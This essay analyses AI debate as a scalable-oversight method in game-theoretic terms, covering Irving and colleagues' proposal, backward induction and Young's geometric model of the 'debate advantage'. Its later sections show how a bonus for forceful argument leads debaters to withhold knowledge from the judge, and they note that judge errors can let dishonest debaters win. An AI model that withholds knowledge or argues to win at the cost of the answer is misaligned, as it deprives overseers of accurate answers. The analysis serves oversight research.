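# First-Mover Incentives and Coordination Failure in Sequential AI Debate

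## Debate between AI systems as a game

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work a human cannot check unaided. Two systems argue over a question before a judge, who may know much less than either of them, and the judge decides which one earns the reward. If each debater has a reason to look for the other's mistakes, the judge only has to follow an argument rather than solve the problem. Researchers consider debate a form of *scalable oversight*, meaning supervision that keeps working as AI systems become more capable than the people who supervise them.

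Debate is a game because the debaters take turns and earn rewards that depend on what both of them do, so game theory can show what behavior its rules encourage. Those rules can encourage debaters to withhold information. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Robin Young, 2026) models a debate in which each side holds part of the best answer and earns a bonus for arguing forcefully. If the bonus is large enough, the first debater gains by withholding its part, the second does the same, and the judge never sees the combined answer. The debaters in the original proposal could not suffer a joint loss like this because they had no interests in common.

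### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both agents see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the agent "who said the most useful true thing". The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent tries to maximize its probability of winning. (Strictly, the two probabilities sum to one, but subtracting a half from each makes the sum zero without changing either agent's choices.) Debate is chiefly a training method, and a trained system can give its answer without debating.

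Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first agent, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange goes on until one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind. The judge sees a single line of argument rather than every destination and consideration, but that line is chosen by two opponents who each have a strong incentive to attack the other's weakest point.

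The scheme depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If the claim holds, Irving and colleagues expect both agents to settle into telling the truth as convincingly as they can. In their analogy from complexity theory, a judge limited to quick calculations who checks answers directly can handle the class of problems called NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. The same judge, watching a long enough debate between perfect players, can handle PSPACE, which contains NP and also such questions as who wins a turn-limited game of Go. In their one experiment, an image classifier that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels and the liar had to commit to its false label in advance.

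Researchers still model debate as a zero-sum game. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) define a debate protocol as rules and rewards that induce a two-player zero-sum game. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) still lists debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight. Debate's usefulness seems to depend on the judge. In experiments on ten scientific and technological discoveries, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved human participants' judgments, while its effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy.

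### Players, strategies and equilibrium

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) gives a compact account of the standard vocabulary for analysing such games. A game has *players*, a set of *strategies* for each player, and a *payoff* for each player, which is a number that depends on the strategies of all of them. A rational player here is one that tries to make its own payoff as large as possible. The payoff can reflect anything the player cares about, so a rational player need not be selfish.

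Players in a *simultaneous* game choose without seeing one another's choices, while players in a *sequential* game take turns, and those who move later know the earlier moves. A debate can combine the two. In the formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), the debaters pick their answers simultaneously and then take turns making arguments. The second debater's payoff is always the negative of the first's.

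In a sequential game, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies what the player would do at every point where its turn might come, including points that actual play never reaches.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. All the players may still prefer another outcome, but reaching it would require at least two of them to change strategies together.

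### Solving a game from its last move

The definition is too broad for sequential games. A simplified version of the ultimatum game shows why (Apt and Simon treat the full game). The first player proposes to divide 100 euros either evenly or with 90 for itself and 10 for the second player. The second player hears the proposal and accepts or rejects it. If it rejects, both get nothing.

| First player proposes | Second player | First player gets | Second player gets |
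|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | accepts | 50 | 50 |
| Even split | rejects | 0 | 0 |
| 90–10 | accepts | 90 | 10 |
| 90–10 | rejects | 0 | 0 |

*Backward induction* solves the game by starting from the last move. If the first player proposes an even split, the second player gets 50 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so it accepts. If the first player proposes 90–10, the second player gets 10 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so it also accepts. The first player can work out both replies beforehand, so it is choosing between 50 and 90 for itself, and it proposes 90–10.

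The second player could instead plan to accept the even split but reject 90–10. The first player then does best to offer the even split, since proposing 90–10 would bring it nothing. The second player gets 50 euros and cannot do better by changing its plan. This pair of strategies is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, and a more appealing one, but it depends on the second player's threat to reject 90–10. If the first player proposed 90–10 anyway, the second would have to give up 10 euros to carry out the threat, and a player that cares only about its payoff would not do so.

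The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter concept to exclude threats of this sort. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. The game above has three Nash equilibria, but only the one that backward induction finds is subgame-perfect. Apt and Simon show that backward induction yields exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria in any finite game where the players see all earlier moves. There is only one such equilibrium if no player is ever indifferent between two endings it might have to choose between.

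Backward induction assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Apt and Simon add that people who play the ultimatum game in experiments often do not behave as either kind of equilibrium predicts. Results from backward induction therefore describe ideal players, and whether a trained language model resembles one is a separate empirical question.

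### Three games of cooperation

Much of the theory of cooperation uses games with two players and two actions, *cooperate* and *defect*. When the game is the same for both players, four payoffs with traditional names describe it: the *reward*, which each player gets if both cooperate; the *punishment*, which each gets if both defect; the *temptation*, which a player gets for defecting while the other cooperates; and the *sucker's payoff*, which a player gets for cooperating while the other defects.

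*Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (Peña, Garcia and Handfield, 2026) sets three conditions for a game of this kind to be a cooperative dilemma. Both players must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, each must want the other to cooperate whatever it does itself, and there must be some incentive to defect. That incentive can be greed (the temptation exceeds the reward), fear (the punishment exceeds the sucker's payoff), or both. Greed and fear together give the prisoner's dilemma, fear alone gives the stag hunt, and greed alone gives the snowdrift game, also known as chicken. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) sorts the dilemmas between debating partners into the same three types.

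| Game | Payoffs from best to worst | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | temptation, reward, punishment, sucker's payoff | 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Stag hunt | reward, temptation, punishment, sucker's payoff | 4, 3, 3, 0 |
| Snowdrift game | temptation, reward, sucker's payoff, punishment | 4, 3, 2, 0 |

Each has its everyday story.

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Bill and Rose each own a cap and would each prefer the other's, but each would like best to have both, so neither hands one over. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997).
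- **Stag hunt.** Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so each goes for the stag only if confident that the other will.
- **Snowdrift game.** Two drivers sit on either side of a snowdrift, and each would rather the other did the shovelling but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck.

In the stag hunt example, the temptation and punishment payoffs are equal, and definitions differ on whether a stag hunt allows this. Peña and colleagues put temptation strictly above punishment because they require that a player always wants its partner to cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires only that the reward come first and the sucker's payoff last, so its definition includes games in which a defector does better if its partner also defects. The snowdrift payoffs follow the method in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma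 and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005). A cleared road is worth 4 to each driver, and clearing it costs 2, which the drivers share if both dig.

In these stories the players choose at the same time. If one moves first instead, backward induction shows that the effect depends on the payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, taking turns neither helps nor hurts. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today has no reason to return it tomorrow. The other foresees this and withholds help, so both lose their harvests. In the stag hunt, taking turns helps both players. The first hunter can set out after the stag and count on the second to join, because the second gets 4 by joining and 3 by hunting hares. In the snowdrift game, taking turns benefits the first driver, who stays in the car. The second then shovels, since shovelling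 (2) is better than being stuck (0), and the first gets 4.

### Debates with common and opposed interests

In a zero-sum game, any outcome that is better for one player is worse for the other, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Irving and colleagues accept this consequence in their example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob counters with Bali. If Alice then said that Hawaii is better still, Irving and colleagues would have the judge award the debate to Bob, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. They grant that this would be unnatural among people, who learn from each other as they talk, but argue that fully trained debaters will already be using the best arguments available. That assumption is more plausible for two copies of one system than for two systems that know different things.

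A designer who wants the best possible answer could instead reward both debaters according to its quality. If they had no other reward, their interests would coincide completely. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) places this case at one end of a range, with directly opposed rewards at the other. In the *mixed-motive* games in between, the players' rewards neither coincide nor strictly conflict. *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), which takes the term from the economist Thomas Schelling, gives the example of AI agents that negotiate for rival governments at a summit. The agents need each other to avoid deadlock, but each also has a national interest to advance. Debate protocols vary in the same way. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) defines a competitive form, in which each debater's payoff is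 the probability that the judge adopts its answer, alongside forms in which the debaters collaborate or seek consensus.

Removing competition entirely would be risky. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents whenever both are honest, but objected that nobody has an independent definition of honesty to apply. Two agents with a joint reward could agree on statements that are consistent but all false. Competition gives each debater an incentive to expose the other's false statements, so a designer has reason to keep some of it even when the answer needs contributions from both.

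Combining a shared reward for the final answer with a prize for winning creates a conflict in each debater's incentives. Suppose both debaters receive the judge's score for the final answer, and the winner receives 3 more points. A debater that is about to win knows a fact that would raise the score from 5 to 7 but make its opponent win. It would gain 2 points and lose 3 by disclosing the fact, so it withholds it, even though disclosure would improve the answer and gain the opponent 5 points. If the prize were only 1 point, the debater would disclose the fact.

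Young's debaters face the same kind of choice, except that their bonus rewards forceful argument regardless of who wins. The common interest should outweigh a very small bonus but not a very large one. How large must the bonus be before the wish to win outweighs the common interest, and does that size depend on who speaks first?

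## What debaters gain by combining their knowledge

The bonus needed to stop debaters from sharing their knowledge depends on how much sharing improves the answer. Suppose the best answer either debater could produce alone scores 6 with the judge, and the best answer that draws on both debaters' knowledge scores 10. The difference of 4 points is the *debate advantage*, or Δ. If the debaters keep their knowledge to themselves, those 4 points are lost and the designer might as well have trained one model. If Δ is zero, withholding knowledge doesn't lower the score.

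Young compares debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a single model learns by criticizing its own answers against a set of written principles. Δ, which Young derives from geometry, is therefore the most that a debate could add to the score of the better of two models, each trained alone.

### Knowledge as a subspace

Every possible answer corresponds to an arrow (a vector) in a space with many dimensions. Each model can produce only the arrows that lie in its own *subspace*, which is a line, a plane or some higher-dimensional equivalent. The judge's standard is an arrow w of length 1 that points towards better answers. The score of an answer y is K(y) = ⟨w, h(y)⟩, the inner product of w and the answer's arrow h(y). If h(y) also has length 1, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are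 at right angles.

A model on its own does best with the arrow in its subspace that lies closest to w. Its score is then the length of w's *projection* onto the subspace, meaning the shadow that w casts there under light falling at right angles. (This requires the model to have an answer of length 1 in every direction of its subspace. Young does not state the requirement, and a model with finitely many possible answers could meet it only approximately.)

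In the smallest nontrivial case, models A and B have one direction each. The two directions are at right angles, and w lies midway between them, at 45 degrees to both. Alone, each model scores cos 45°, or about 0.707. Together, they can combine their directions in equal parts to get w itself and score 1, so Δ is 1 − 0.707, or about 0.293.

For the general formula, let A be the model that does better alone, with score K_A. Split the reachable part of w into two pieces at right angles to each other: the piece inside A's subspace, whose length is K_A, and the piece that only B's knowledge makes reachable. Young calls the length of the latter the *private information value*, η. By Pythagoras' theorem, the best joint score is √(K_A² + η²), and therefore

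Δ = √(K_A² + η²) − K_A.

In the example both K_A and η are 0.707, and the formula returns 0.293.

The formula for Δ uses the *sum* of the two models' subspaces, which contains everything in either subspace and also every mixture of an arrow from A with an arrow from B. All of Δ comes from these mixtures. Young writes that debate can reach "any output representable in either model's subspace", but taken literally this would make Δ zero in every case, because the best output in either subspace is the best output of the better model. The formula therefore assumes that debaters can merge what they know into one answer, and gives the value of doing so. It does not show whether they would choose to do this, or would succeed if they tried.

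### How the advantage depends on the models

When η is small compared with K_A, Δ is roughly η²/(2K_A), so doubling η makes Δ about four times as large. When η is much larger than K_A, Δ is close to η, so doubling η roughly doubles Δ. Young describes this as a phase transition from a regime where debate hardly helps to one where it is essential. That term seems too strong, because Δ grows smoothly. If K_A is 0.5, raising η from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.8 raises Δ from 0.010 to 0.039 to 0.140 to 0.443, and the factor by which Δ grows falls gradually from 3.9 to 3.6 to 3.2. The debaters' equilibrium, however, does change abruptly when the bonus λ crosses a threshold.

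Young also claims that the advantage Δ is negligible when the angle between the models is small and "grows without bound" as the angle approaches 90 degrees. The second claim cannot be right, because w has length 1 and so no score exceeds 1. At exactly 90 degrees, η equals B's score alone, which is assumed to be no higher than A's, so Δ can be at most 0.293, the value in the example. The formula behind the claim contains the tangent of half the angle, which is only 1 at 90 degrees.

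The first half holds only for some positions of w. Young obtains it by assuming that w is equally close to both models' directions, measured with the same sign. Take two models that know one direction each and let w lie anywhere in the plane of those directions:

| Angle between the models | Position of w | Each model alone | Together | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | midway between them | 0.707 | 1 | 0.293 |
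| 10° | midway between them | 0.996 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 10° | at right angles to the midway line | 0.087 | 1 | 0.913 |

In the last row, the two models are nearly the same, and the judge cares almost entirely about the small difference between them. Geometrically, they can still reach a perfect score by subtracting one model's arrow from the other's and magnifying the result nearly sixfold. However, it is hard to say what exchange of arguments would correspond to this, and any small error in either arrow would be magnified by the same factor.

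Δ can grow even as two models become more alike. Suppose w is 45 degrees from model A, and model B starts close to w and turns towards A. Δ is 0.181 when B is 10 degrees from A and 0.281 when B is 1 degree from A. It drops to zero when the two coincide, because B no longer adds a direction of its own. How much two models gain by debating therefore depends on where the judge's standard lies as well as on the angle between them.

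The same formula covers more than two debaters if we replace K_A with the existing group's score. Young shows that if each newcomer adds the same private information value, each raises the score by less than the one before. With four models at right angles to one another and w equally close to all of them, the joint score is 0.5 for one model, 0.707 for two, 0.866 for three and 1 for four, so the gains are 0.207, 0.159 and 0.134. If an extra debater must add at least 0.15 to be worth including, the designer should stop at three.

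### Shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge

Young distinguishes three cases:

- **Shared knowledge.** Each model can reach the best joint score alone, so η and Δ are both zero. Two models with identical subspaces are always in this position.
- **One-sided knowledge.** One debater knows the better answer and the other does not.
- **Compositional knowledge.** The best answer needs a part that only A has and a part that only B has.

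Irving and colleagues considered it convenient that two debaters can be copies of one system, because copies are equally capable. According to Young, using copies removes the advantage of debate altogether. That is true of the advantage measured by Δ, but Irving and colleagues wanted debate to help a judge who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, and two identical debaters might still do that.

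Under Young's own definition, Δ is zero in the one-sided case, although Young lists it as a case in which Δ is positive. Δ compares the joint score with the score of the *better* model, and a debater who already knows the best answer can reach the joint score alone. For instance, let A know directions e₁ and e₂, let B know e₁ and e₃, and put w midway between e₁ and e₃. A scores 0.707, B scores 1 and the two together score 1. Debate would improve on A by 0.293 but would not improve on B.

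The example Young offers as proof has the same two subspaces, but w lies midway between e₂ and e₃. Each model scores 0.707 alone, and they score 1 together. This is a case of compositional knowledge because w depends on one direction that only A knows and another that only B knows. Since e₁ doesn't affect the score, the example is the same as the two-line one with an unused dimension added. The accompanying proposition states that model A reveals the best output at equilibrium, but that output lies outside A's subspace, so A could not produce it without B.

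Young argues that both debaters will disclose what they know in this example, because a debater that withheld its knowledge would lose to its opponent. Young does not specify payoffs or an order of moves, and whether the argument succeeds depends on both. Suppose the judge awards victory to the higher-scoring answer, A speaks first, and B may build on whatever A has said. If A discloses its part, B replies with the combined answer, scores 1 and wins. If A withholds its part, B presents its own, scores 0.707 and still wins. A loses either way, so it gains nothing by disclosing. If the debaters instead commit to their answers simultaneously, withholding does lose, but each debater presents only its own half and someone else has to combine them.

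The argument works better when one debater has all the relevant knowledge. With w midway between e₁ and e₃ and simultaneous answers, B wins by giving the answer worth 1 and could at best tie by holding it back. Competition therefore brings out the better answer, which might be useful to a designer who does not know which model to trust. But Δ is zero in this case. Competition gives a debater a much clearer reason to disclose when it has the whole answer than when each debater has a part.

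In Young's other example, neither model can score above zero on its own. Model A knows directions e₁ and e₂, and model B knows e₃ and e₄. The judge's score is the *minimum* of two features: how far the answer extends along e₁ and how far it extends along e₃. A's answers never extend along e₃ and B's never extend along e₁, so one of the two features is always zero. In a debate, A can open with an answer that points along e₁, and B can then add e₃. If the combined answer has length 1, the best mixture has equal parts of both directions and scores 0.707.

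Young acknowledges that a minimum is not a linear score, but adds in a footnote that the example extends to a piecewise-linear approximation compatible with the linear framework. This does not seem to help. Under any linear score, a model scores zero only if w is at right angles to its whole subspace, and if w is at right angles to both subspaces, it is also at right angles to every mixture of them. Two models that each score zero alone therefore score zero together, so the linear framework cannot represent knowledge that is useless until combined, such as the two halves of a password.

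Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) give groups of language models a task of this kind in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Four agents choose among three destinations: West City across a bridge, East Town through a tunnel, or North Hill. All four know that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill, and the other two places have better facilities. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. North Hill is the right choice, but each agent's private fact alone gives it little reason to think so.

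On three tasks like this, agents running GPT-4.1 with divided facts chose correctly less than 1 per cent of the time before discussion and 23 per cent after it. Agents that had all the facts from the start chose correctly 73 per cent of the time. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, Li and colleagues found 30.1 per cent accuracy for groups with divided facts and 80.7 per cent for single agents with complete information. These agents could use a fact once someone mentioned it, but they tended to settle on what they all knew already and did not ask what the others might know. Nobody rewarded them for defending a position, so compositional knowledge can go unused even when agents have no motive to withhold it.

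### How different language models are

If debaters gain by knowing different things, it matters whether real models do. The main evidence that Young cites comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They wanted a measure of similarity that accuracy alone would not inflate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so their results match on 82 per cent by chance. The measure, called CAPA, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

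CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities the models assign to each option as well as their top choices. A value of zero means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 openly available models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models were more alike. Nine models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Differences in accuracy explained part of this, but correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy.

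Another experiment comes closer to measuring Δ. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on the answers of weaker ones, in 12 pairings and on 15 tasks. The strong models improved more when the two models were less similar (the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap). On average, the strong models started at 75.1 per cent accuracy and gained 7.4 points, compared with 11.2 points when they were trained on the correct answers. Counting the questions that only the weak model got right raises the possible gain to 14.1 points. The weak models could therefore have added about 3 points to the accuracy of the strong models trained on correct answers.

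Young suggests that the geometry explains these findings, with the angles between models shrinking as they converge and the debate advantage disappearing. The findings are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Goel and colleagues compared outputs rather than subspaces, used multiple-choice questions, established correlation rather than causation, and left debate for future work. A smaller angle also need not mean a smaller Δ, as turning B towards A shows.

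Good evidence shows that models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guesses. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed.

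Choosing debaters from different model families may help little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple linear classifiers to read from the internal activity of 15 open models whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors in these readings from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Errors in the internal readings were also at least as correlated as errors in the models' written answers, which bears on Young's account because it locates divergence in the models' representations.

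A designer might do better to measure directly how much models differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models wrote responses to open-ended prompts by measuring how well pairs of responses compressed together. Models that wrote more differently shared fewer wrong answers in all ten benchmark families, though the relationship was modest (an average correlation of −0.216).

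Some room for pooling remains. Chen (2026) reports in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that, on one demanding benchmark, the best of 15 models answered 85 per cent of questions correctly, while at least one of the 15 was right on 97 per cent. A perfect method of choosing among the models' answers would therefore score 12 points higher than the best model. This gap resembles one-sided knowledge on each question, with the knowledgeable side changing from one question to the next. It is perhaps the best argument for averaging Δ over many questions, since no single model knows all the answers, even if each answer is known to at least one model.

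Debaters can fail to use the knowledge they hold between them. *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (2026) describes a debate among copies of one model. Varying the copies' prompts and sampling settings raised the share of mathematics problems that at least one copy solved before the debate from 67.8 to 70.0 per cent. After debate, however, the majority of the varied copies was right at most 63.7 per cent of the time, against 67.9 per cent for copies with uniform settings. The varied copies lost correct answers as they converged.

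### Linear scores and perfect judges

Young acknowledges that a linear score is a simplification. A standard such as "helpful, harmless and honest" combines several conditions, and some of them have thresholds. For example, a harmful answer does not become acceptable by being very helpful. Young defends the linear score by arguing that any smooth score is approximately linear near a given answer. This justifies the formula for small improvements, but gives it less support in the compositional case, where the combined answer may be far from anything either model would produce alone.

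The geometry also treats a model's knowledge as a set of directions in a space that both models share. Research on language models' internal representations partly supports this. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds evidence that networks represent some features as directions, but also counterexamples to the claim that they represent all features this way, such as the days of the week, which models arrange in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls that universal claim "almost certainly false" for current architectures but defends linear approximations as useful. If the two models have different architectures, a researcher would first have to align their representations, and Young notes that the resulting angles may partly reflect the alignment method. The geometry probably fits best when developers have fine-tuned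 both models from the same base for different specialties, such as law and medicine.

The assumption of a perfect judge matters more. In Young's model, the judge scores every answer exactly as the standard requires. A designer with such a judge would have little need for debate as oversight and could simply collect answers and score them. Debate's remaining use would be to create answers that neither model would have offered alone. Young accepts that a real judge might fail to recognize a combined answer even after the debaters had constructed it. The designer would then lose some or all of Δ even though both debaters had shared their knowledge. A judge with systematic errors could do worse still. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a result that such errors can allow dishonest debaters to win.

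When judges are imperfect, the knowledge gap between debater and judge matters as well as the gap between the debaters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) had one model propose solutions to coding and logic problems and another criticize them before a weaker judge. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. Three of five pairings met both conditions. In the other two, debate had no effect, and the judges checked far less once a critic had spoken. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single independent critique provided most of the benefit.

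## The bonus for forceful argument and the point where sharing collapses

In the running example, two debaters who combine their knowledge can raise the score from 6 to 10. Proposition 17 of Young's paper gives the size of the bonus for forceful argument that would stop ideal debaters from sharing what they know. In this example, any bonus above that 4-point gain is enough.

### Two actions and three scores

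Each debater acts once. It can either *share*, by contributing its best private knowledge to a joint answer, or *argue hard*, by pressing its own position. (Young calls these actions "generous" and "strategic".) The second mover sees what the first did before it chooses.

The judge's score K depends only on the two actions. It is R if both debaters share, P if both argue hard, and S if only one shares. Young assumes that R > P > S. Suppose a hospital asks whether it may treat a patient with an unlicensed drug, and one debater knows the pharmacology while the other knows the law. If both put what they know into a single recommendation, it scores 10. If each defends its own recommendation, the judge gets two complete but poorly informed answers, and the score is 6. If one debater contributes to a joint answer that the other refuses to help with, the result is muddled and scores 2.

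Both debaters receive the whole of K, and a debater that argues hard also receives the bonus λ. Its payoff is therefore

U = K + λ if it argues hard, and U = K if it shares.

A debater collects the bonus even if the judge is unmoved and the final answer is poor. The game has four possible endings, shown here with the first mover's payoff before the second mover's:

```
First mover
 |
 |-- shares ------> Second mover
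 |                   |-- shares ------> score R   payoffs (R, R)
 |                   |-- argues hard -> score S   payoffs (S, S + λ)
 |
 |-- argues hard -> Second mover
                     |-- shares ------> score S   payoffs (S + λ, S)
                     |-- argues hard -> score P   payoffs (P + λ, P + λ)
```

### Working back from the second mover

If the first mover has shared, the second mover gets R by sharing and S + λ by arguing hard, so it shares when the bonus λ is below R − S. With R = 10 and S = 2, it shares for any bonus below 8.

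If the first mover has argued hard, the second mover gets S by sharing and P + λ by arguing hard. Since P is above S and the bonus λ is never negative, the second mover always argues hard.

The first mover can predict both replies. If it argues hard, so will the second mover, and it gets P + λ. If it shares and the bonus is below R − S, the second mover shares too and the first mover gets R. It therefore prefers to share if R is greater than P + λ, or in other words if λ is below R − P. If the bonus is above R − S, sharing would bring the first mover only S, so it argues hard. Because R − P is smaller than R − S, the first mover gives up on sharing before the second mover does, and the threshold that decides the outcome is

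λ* = R − P,

which is 4 in the example. A bonus on either side of each threshold gives three cases:

| Bonus λ | Second mover's reply to sharing | First mover's payoff from sharing | First mover's payoff from arguing hard | Equilibrium | Each debater's payoff | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | shares (10 against 5) | 10 | 9 | both share | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | shares (10 against 7) | 10 | 11 | both argue hard | 11 | 6 |
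| 9 | argues hard (11 against 10) | 2 | 15 | both argue hard | 15 | 6 |

When the bonus is 5, the second mover would share if the first mover did, and the judge would see an answer worth 10. The first mover knows this and still argues hard, because it prefers 11 to 10. Distrust is therefore not the cause, and a promise to reciprocate would not change the first mover's decision. Once the first mover has argued hard, the second mover cannot improve the joint answer by sharing alone, which would lower the answer's score from 6 to 2 and the second mover's payoff from 11 to 2.

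Young says that the first mover defects in this case because the "temptation payoff" P + λ exceeds R. Temptation usually means the payoff for defecting against a partner who cooperates, which here would be S + λ, or 7, less than the 10 for mutual sharing. The first mover defects because it expects its opponent to argue as hard as it does and prefers that outcome to mutual sharing, not because it hopes to exploit a generous opponent.

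Bonuses of 5 and 9 produce the same debate, with two forceful speeches and a score of 6. A designer who read only the transcripts could not tell whether the second mover would have cooperated if the first had shared. To find out, an experimenter would have to make the first mover share and observe the reply.

When the bonus is exactly 4, the first mover is indifferent, so both outcomes are equilibria. When it is exactly 8, the second mover is indifferent about how to answer an offer to share. The second case is a technical exception to Young's claim that the equilibrium is unique above λ*, but every equilibrium there still ends with both debaters arguing hard.

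### The drop from R to P

Young calls the change at λ* a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing just below zero. The term fits better here than it did for the debate advantage. The equilibrium score stays at 10 as the bonus rises from 0 to 3.9, falls to 6 by 4.1, and stays there up to 100. A designer who raised the bonus gradually would get no warning from the score, which doesn't decline before the drop, or from the debaters' payoffs, since each debater gets 10 just below the threshold and barely more than 10 just above it.

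The threshold for the bonus and the drop in the score both equal R − P, so the more the debaters can add by sharing, the larger the bonus needed to stop them. If sharing raised the score only from 6 to 6.5, a bonus of 0.6 would prevent it, but the designer would lose only half a point.

This also means the jump can disappear when scores are averaged across questions. Suppose a designer uses one bonus for many questions, and the gain from sharing varies evenly from 0 to 8 points across them. A bonus of 2 stops the debaters from sharing on a quarter of the questions. Sharing helps least on these questions, so this removes only a sixteenth of the total gain. A bonus of 4 stops sharing on half of the questions and removes a quarter of the gain, and a bonus of 6 stops it on three quarters and removes nine sixteenths. As the bonus rises, the average score falls along a curve, even though the score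 on each question falls in a single step.

### Doubts about the second mover

The first mover in Young's game is certain of the reply it will get. In practice it might not know how large the second mover's bonus is, or whether the second mover has the missing knowledge and would recognize an opportunity to combine it. Let p be the probability that the second mover shares after the first has done so, and suppose that it still always answers hard argument with hard argument. Sharing is then worth pR + (1 − p)S to the first mover, while arguing hard is worth P + λ. The first mover shares only if

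λ < (R − P) − (1 − p)(R − S).

In the example, the right-hand side is 4 − 8(1 − p). If p falls from 1 to 0.9, the threshold falls from 4 to 3.2, so a bonus of 3.5 that was harmless before now prevents sharing. The threshold is 2 when p is 0.75 and 0 when p is 0.5. If p is below 0.5, the first mover argues hard even without a bonus, because doing so guarantees it a payoff of 6.

The mismatch score S affects the threshold only when the first mover is unsure of the reply. With p at 0.9, the threshold is 3.5 if a mismatch scores 5 and 3 if it scores 0. First movers have more reason for caution when their contribution would be useless or harmful without the other half.

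Nobody seems to have measured p for a debate of this kind, but there are figures from simpler games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play repeated games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and recorded how often each model cooperated after its partner had just cooperated. Using four of these rates as p gives very different thresholds in the running example:

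| Second mover | Cooperated after cooperation | Largest bonus at which the first mover shares |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | none |

Newer models have since replaced these, and the rates could overstate or understate how often debaters would reciprocate. In a repeated game, a player has reason to reciprocate because its partner can retaliate in the next round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 77.5 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated, but never in the tenth and final round, and a debater that speaks only once is always in its final round. But reciprocating in a prisoner's dilemma lowers a player's payoff in the current round, whereas the second mover in Young's game gains by reciprocating whenever the bonus is below 8. Models that pursued only their own payoff would therefore reciprocate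 more readily in Young's game than in the last round of Affonso's.

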